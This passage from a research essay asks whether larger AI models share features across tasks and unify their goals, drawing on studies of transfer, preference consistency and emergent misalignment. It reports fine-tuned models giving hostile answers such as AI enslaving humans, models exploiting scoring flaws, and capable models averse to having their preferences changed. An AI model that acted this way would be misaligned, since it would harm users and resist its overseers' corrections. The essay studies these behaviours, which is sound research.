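None of the comparisons by size shows a clear fall in sharing between tasks as models grow. At least for language, this counts against the simplest version of the spare-capacity view, on which larger models should share less.

A better explanation may be that shared features help models learn. A model that represents plurals the same way in English and Turkish can apply what it learns from a huge amount of English text to the much smaller amount of Turkish. This lowers its error regardless of its capacity.

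Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that training mostly on English might even help models share abstractions across languages. A model could first learn good abstractions from one language and then extend them to others, whereas balanced training might lead it to learn a separate version for each language and never merge them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested models trained with different proportions of English and found shared representations even when no language was dominant, so merging doesn't seem to require learning one language first.

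### When training on one task helps another

Transfer is a more practical test of sharing, because training on one task can improve another only if both depend on some of the same parameters. In 2021, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google trained language models of several sizes to follow instructions on dozens of tasks, then tested them on types of task left out of the training. On these new tasks, the training improved models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse.

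The Google researchers suggested that learning the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity, while the larger models had enough left to learn the general skill of following instructions. The budget argument predicts the opposite for a model that is short of space. If the researchers were right, the small models filled up with task-specific rules first, which we would expect if gradient descent makes the easiest improvements first.

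Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit from size in reinforcement learning. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, they trained agents on 283 tasks involving simulated robots and Atari games. Their method relies on a *value network*, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Earlier researchers had often avoided training one such network on many tasks at once because the tasks conflicted, meaning that a change to the parameters that improved one task made another worse.

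On a set of nine tasks with a humanoid robot, conflicts between tasks became less frequent as the value network grew. This could mean that a larger network keeps tasks further apart, or that it finds more changes that help several tasks at once. A count of conflicts doesn't distinguish between the two. If the similarity between two tasks' updates rises from −0.3 to either 0 or 0.3, the tasks no longer conflict, but they help each other only at 0.3.

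An agent that had trained on many tasks learned new ones faster than an agent that started from scratch, and the benefit grew with both the size of the network and the number of earlier tasks. The agent must have shared something between tasks, because complete separation would have left it nothing to carry over. However, these gains depended on a design that keeps large networks stable. When Nauman and colleagues enlarged a standard network, its performance got worse, even though the training data was more varied than in single-task training.

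They also compared two designs for handling many tasks. One gives each task its own output stage. The other uses the same network for every task and feeds it a short list of learned numbers that identifies the task. The second design did better at every size tested. In training, tasks with similar robot bodies ended up with similar lists, although nobody had labeled which tasks were alike.

These agents shared a method without sharing a goal. They reused what they had learned about how a body moves, but each task kept its own reward, and the list of numbers indicated to the network which reward applied. So more transfer in larger models is not enough to show that their motivations have merged.

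### Interference can get worse with size

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports the opposite effect of size on interference. In its experiments with reinforcement learning on maths problems, learning to solve some problems could make a model less likely to solve others. This *negative interference* was more severe in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters than in smaller models. When each model could make many attempts at a problem, after training the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes solved fewer problems than a model with 1.5 billion.

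The result seems to conflict with the findings on OLMo and simulated robots, but the training was very different. Maths problems draw on many of the same skills, which the model already has from pretraining. If reinforcement learning mainly adjusts a style of working that the model uses on every problem, a change that helps with most problems may hurt on the rest. Such interference is a sign of sharing, since fully separate rules couldn't disrupt each other. The larger model's problem may therefore have been too much sharing, although a comparison within one family of models can't establish that.

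A measurement of the whole network can also hide both interference and sharing between tasks. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compared the updates that maths problems and question answering produced in the same model during reinforcement learning. Across all parameters, the similarity stayed close to zero, as if the tasks were unrelated. But within individual modules, the updates consistently conflicted in some places and reinforced each other in others. For example, two equally important modules with similarities of 0.4 and −0.4 would give an overall similarity of zero. The paper treats its measurement only as a hint about where interference occurs.

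### How one network can do both

The utility rule from the toy experiments also applies to tasks that overlap. If two tasks use the same feature, the feature's utility is the sum of its utilities in the two tasks. The rule can therefore be used to work out how sharing would change with width.

The two tasks are the same as before, with frequencies of 95% and 5%. In one version, they share only their strongest feature. In another, they share only their fifth feature, which is a subtler similarity. The table shows how many features the network has for the rare task, and how many of those it shares with the common task.

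| Width | Nothing in common | Strongest feature in common | Fifth feature in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 1, shared | None |
| 5 | 1, not shared | 1, shared | 1, not shared |
| 6 | 1, not shared | 1, shared | 2, of which 1 shared |
| 10 | 2, not shared | 2, of which 1 shared | 3, of which 1 shared |
| 16 | 3, not shared | 3, of which 1 shared | 4, of which 1 shared |

When the tasks are obviously similar, even the narrowest network uses the similarity. A wider network keeps the shared feature but adds others specific to the rare task, so the proportion of shared features falls. When the similarity is subtle, narrow networks don't learn it, and sharing appears only at width 6. Widening a network can therefore raise or lower the proportion of shared features, depending on how easy the similarity is to find. This might explain some of the mixed results on languages. The similarity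 between English and Chinese is harder to find than that between English and French, and the larger Claude model gained most on pairs with different writing systems.

A model can also share processing between tasks at one stage of a computation and separate it at another. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found that models represent meaning in a form common to many languages, then turn it into a particular language in the final layers. Researchers could switch the output language by changing a few language features in those layers. The Gaperon model similarly uses a shared trigger detector, then separate routes to French and German.

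The rule gives a similar result for the 100-task example. Suppose all 100 tasks are equally common, and each has one task-specific feature with a strength of 1. Each of these features then has a utility of 1% × 1 = 0.01. Suppose another feature, such as "what the user wants", is useful in every task but has a strength of only 0.1 in each. Its utility across all the tasks is 0.1, ten times that of any task-specific feature, so even a network of width 1 would learn it. A network of width 101 would learn the shared feature and all 100 task-specific ones.

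In this calculation, a larger network starts with what the tasks have in common and adds the exceptions and details later. It doesn't replace a shared aim with separate rules, or the reverse. But the calculation assumes that the shared feature and the task-specific ones do different jobs. The toy network can't store the same feature twice, so the calculation can't show whether a network would learn one shared goal or a hundred separate rules that produce the same behaviour.

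## Do motivations become more unified as models grow?

A model can use the same knowledge and skills on many tasks without pursuing the same thing on all of them. Ngo expects goals to compress much as beliefs do, but goals are harder to observe than shared features. Researchers usually measure something easier, such as whether a model's answers are consistent or whether it has the same style on every subject, like flattering people. A model could have either without having a goal that guides what it does across tasks.

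Size is also hard to isolate, because most of the available studies compare released models.

### Preferences that fit together

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models' stated preferences were consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, usually ten times per question and with the options in both orders. They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones.

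To each model's choices they fitted a set of *utilities*, numbers for how much the model values each outcome. Every outcome x has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the chance that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should pick x 92% of the time. With spreads of 1, it should pick x only 76% of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the model's preferences are consistent.

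Models' preferences became more consistent as the models became more capable. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

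These trends don't isolate the effect of model size. Mazeika and colleagues mostly plotted their results against scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the models came from several families and generations. A weak model may also produce cycles because it doesn't understand the outcomes well enough to compare them.

A consistent ranking also doesn't imply a single goal. A model could value money, animals and human health separately, score each outcome on all three and add up the scores. Its ranking would never contain a cycle, even with a hundred separate values. Consistency does require the model to weigh its values against each other in the same way every time, so the result is relevant to Ngo's point that an agent needs some way to settle conflicts between its values. More capable models seem to settle these conflicts more reliably, but possibly without replacing the values with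 a broader one.

Another of the tests comes closer to testing for a shared goal. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which a starting situation makes a final outcome more or less likely, as working hard makes a promotion more likely. If a model values hard work only because it leads to promotion, its utility for hard work should follow from its utility for promotion. This held more closely for more capable models, and much less closely when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. Treating some values as means to others is part of what Ngo calls value systematization. But each scenario has its own final outcomes, so the test can't show whether a model values these outcomes for the sake of something they have in common.

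The researchers also trained linear predictors to read utilities from models' internal activity, and these worked better in larger models. This suggests that larger models represent how good an outcome is in a form that could guide many choices, though they may only be representing what people generally think is good. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which the researchers tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. If so, preferences may become more consistent because models learn a clearer picture of human values from text, without any pressure to save space.

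### Wording and order

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether a model's stated preferences shift with the wording of the question by translating the questions into other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long passages of software code. The resulting utilities were highly correlated. However, they reported these checks for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show whether preferences become less sensitive to wording across the full range of models.

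The order of the options had a clearer effect. On pairs where its preference was weak, GPT-4o tended to choose whichever option was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and it made the utilities fit much better. The interpretation is reasonable, but some of the consistency appears only after averaging. All the rewordings also forced a choice, so they can't show how many preferences would remain if a model could answer that it was indifferent.

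More capable models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This fits the objection that an AI may try to protect its goals, which would work against merging them. The researchers note that this finding doesn't show current models resisting such changes.

### Consistent errors and random ones

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied models' mistakes instead of their preferences. A model that pursues the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time. They asked models each question at least 30 times and divided the error into *bias*, the consistent part, and *variance*, the random part. They call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

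One version of this measure uses squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one. The table applies it to one multiple-choice question, using invented response rates.

| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Right 60% of the time, otherwise the same wrong answer | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
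| Right 90% of the time, otherwise the same wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The clearest result was that models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent even though they were about as accurate.

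The effect of model size on incoherence depended on question difficulty. In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than size did. Comparing models within a family is cleaner than mixing developers, but the researchers had no control over how the companies trained each size.

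In a synthetic experiment, Hägele and colleagues varied model size while keeping the training data the same. They trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Since every example had the same kind of objective, the models had no separate goals to merge.

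The measure also makes the results on size harder to interpret. In the last two rows of the table, every mistake is the same wrong answer, yet error-incoherence rises because the model makes that mistake less often. A larger model could therefore look more incoherent on hard questions partly because it gets them right more often. Higher accuracy doesn't always raise error-incoherence across a whole set of questions, though. A model that gets most questions right every time and a few wrong every time has an error-incoherence of zero, which may be why the figure falls on easy questions.

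The more important limitation for the question of merging is that the measure captures only consistency. A model that acted reliably on each of a hundred separate motives would have no variance, while a model that pursued a single goal poorly would have a lot. In an example the researchers chose for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt when asked a question about being disconnected. This shows that a model may have no settled answer about something as basic as its own continued operation, but it doesn't show how many motives were competing.

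Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more often through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Their tasks had clear correct answers, so this problem hardly arose. It could matter a great deal in reinforcement learning, where the score is often an imperfect measure of what developers want.

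### When a narrow lesson spreads

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour on one task and see whether it changes elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*. It would not have happened if the model had completely separate rules for programming and conversation.

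The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and near zero in weaker models. Betley and colleagues also report that other researchers found that the rate rose with size in open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, except in the Gemma family.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) covered a much wider range of model sizes, up to 671 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy each of 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code and a second copy on secure code, then compared how the two copies completed 240 neutral sentences. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The gap between the copies' scores tended to grow with model size, with a correlation of 0.67. When the researchers trained models on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation was 0.90.

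This evidence that larger models are more unified looks good, but it depends heavily on a few very large models. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and a Qwen3 model (235 billion) showed the effect in both training runs on code. The gap also didn't always grow with size. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters averaged about 1.5 points, against 1.1 for the much larger Qwen3 model, although the Llama result was statistically significant in only one run. GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. All the models trained on the same code, but they differed in developer, pretraining and learning rate.

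Schreiber and Goldstein cite mixed results from other researchers. On medical data, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with 0–9% for one with 8 billion. Another comparison, of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, found larger ones slightly less affected, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

A larger model may also misbehave more widely just because it learns the narrow behaviour more thoroughly. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) separated how thoroughly a model learns a behaviour from how widely the behaviour spreads. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, varying the amount of data and many training settings. They compared how often each model behaved this way on the subject it had trained on and on other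 subjects.

For each pair of subjects, the points for all five models fell close to one line after a transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. For example, the rate of unsafe medical advice largely determined the rate of unsafe advice about home repairs, whichever model gave it. Flattery spread almost completely, so a model that flattered users on half of the legal questions did so on about half of the financial ones. There were exceptions, such as one pairing in which unsafe behaviour spread much less in an OLMo model than in the others.

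If larger models follow the same line, their wider misbehaviour would reflect stronger learning rather than more sharing. The largest model in this study was only twice the size of the smallest, so it can't show whether this holds at 671 billion parameters. But it does show that researchers need to compare models that have learned the narrow behaviour equally well.

In all of these experiments, the behaviour that spreads looks more like a style than a goal. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". A model that writes insecure code, praises Nazi ideology and recommends dangerous activities behaves like a certain kind of character, but its actions don't serve a common goal.

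### Is the broad change easier to learn?

The compression argument could explain the spread. "Be harmful" might take fewer bits to specify than "write insecure code, but behave well everywhere else". If so, training should produce the broad change first, or at least favor it when pressure for simple solutions increases.

On code, models usually learned the narrow task first. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of the models during training and found that they had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the wider misbehaviour became detectable. This fits the idea that gradient descent makes the easiest improvements first and reaches broader solutions later. Some of the delay may come from the measurement, since a small change in behaviour can begin well before it is statistically significant.

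On medical advice, broad misbehaviour appeared earlier, when models had learned only about 39% of the task on average. But reckless medical advice is already a kind of harm, and many of the test sentences were about harm, so the narrow task and the broad misbehaviour were more alike from the start. In a few cases, the model also became less truthful as it learned to write insecure code, as if it had learned a general habit of deception that covered both.

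Mukherjee and colleagues tested the role of simplicity more directly by strengthening weight decay and restricting training to small LoRA updates. If the model learned the broad change because it was simpler, both measures should have made the behaviour spread more at a given level of learning, but they made little difference in the 14-billion-parameter model. Training only the last three layers had a larger effect and made unsafe behaviour spread less, so the location of the change mattered more than the pressure to keep it simple.

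One reason harmful training can cause broad misbehaviour may be that the model already contains the internal patterns that produce it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that exist before the harmful training and are common to four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Blocking these directions throughout training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model with no harmful training produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases.

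This resembles Carlsmith's picture of a goal as a pointer to a concept that the model already has. Pretraining supplies the description of a harmful character, and fine-tuning only has to make that character more active. Betley and colleagues found no similar spread of misbehaviour when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for the same insecure code, for instance for teaching. What the examples imply about the assistant's intentions might explain that difference, but the length of a rule for writing the code can't explain it.

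A direct test would be to train one model to misbehave only in medicine and another to misbehave everywhere, then compare how much each model had to change. Repeating this at several model sizes, with the same pretraining data, would show whether the advantage of the broad solution grows with size.

### Earlier goals shape later ones

If fine-tuning builds on what a model already has, its motivations should depend on the order of its training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in small agents that move through mazes. Each agent trained in one or two stages. In the first, it earned reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and in the second, if there was one, for reaching a different object. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it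 had never trained on, and recorded which it reached first. The study covered more than 100 training sequences and 276 pairs of objects.

The agents had sensible preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score, much like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. About 90% of the predictions were correct about which object the agents chose more often. So even small agents can have fairly consistent preferences. The objects' scores partly reflected how much the agents had come to value individual colours and shapes, an example of several values producing one consistent ranking.

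Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, with crosses having the strongest effect and black the weakest. "Go to crosses" and "go to black things" look about equally short in English, so describing the goals in words would not have predicted this difference, but describing them in terms of what the network detects most easily might have.

Values from the first stage also persisted through the second, even when acting on them earned no reward there. If both stages shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. For example, an agent that trains on red crosses and then black crosses already has a reason to approach the black ones because they are crosses, so it has little need to learn to value black, or to value red if the order is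 reversed.

This is a problem for any argument based only on the length of the finished rule. Both agents have trained on the same two objects, and "go to crosses" is an equally short summary of both sets of tasks. An argument from description length can account for training history by counting only the bits a network has to add to what it already has, but then its prediction depends on the order of training.

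In the 100-task example, each separate rule takes 300 bits, and a shared goal takes 5,000 bits plus 50 per task. Suppose training always produces whichever solution adds fewer bits for the tasks at hand.

| How the tasks arrive | Bits added by rules | Bits added by the shared goal | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at once | 30,000 | 10,000 | Shared goal |
| Ten at a time, with no shared goal yet | 3,000 per batch | 5,500 for the first batch it covers | Rules |
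| Ten at a time, with the goal already learned | 3,000 per batch | 500 per batch | Shared goal |

In the second row, the network adds rules in every batch until they take up 30,000 bits, three times what the shared goal would have taken. By then, switching to the goal would take another 10,000 bits and earn no extra reward. Steady pressure to remove unnecessary parameters, such as weight decay, could still cause the switch. Without that pressure, the same network, whatever its size, can end up with either solution to the same 100 tasks. The outcome in the toy model of reward-seeking similarly depends on how common a motive is when training starts.

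Language models show a related effect. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models while a prompt gave them a role, such as a playful mentor or a competitor. They first trained some of the models to respond to ordinary web text in that role as they would by default, then gave all the models the same training in a new behaviour. In all nine conditions, the new behaviour spread more widely beyond the role in models that had the extra training. One such behaviour was exploiting flaws in scoring, which the extra training did not cover. With the extra training, a measure of how narrowly this behaviour stayed within its role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0 for the competitor and from 18.5 to about zero for the mentor.

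Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that behaved better before training on insecure code deteriorated more, even after accounting for size. Large commercial models usually get more safety training than small research models, so when models are compared by parameter count, an apparent effect of size can easily come from differences in earlier training.

None of these studies varies model size alone and counts how many distinct goals each model has. Brown and Young's method suggests one way to do this. They model an agent's preferences with a few hidden variables and simulate how training shifts those variables toward higher reward. Given the agent's training sequence, they can predict its choices well. Researchers could train networks of several widths on the same sequences and count how many variables they need to predict each network's choices in unfamiliar mazes. If wider networks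 needed fewer, that would be direct evidence that size helps to merge goals, at least in mazes.
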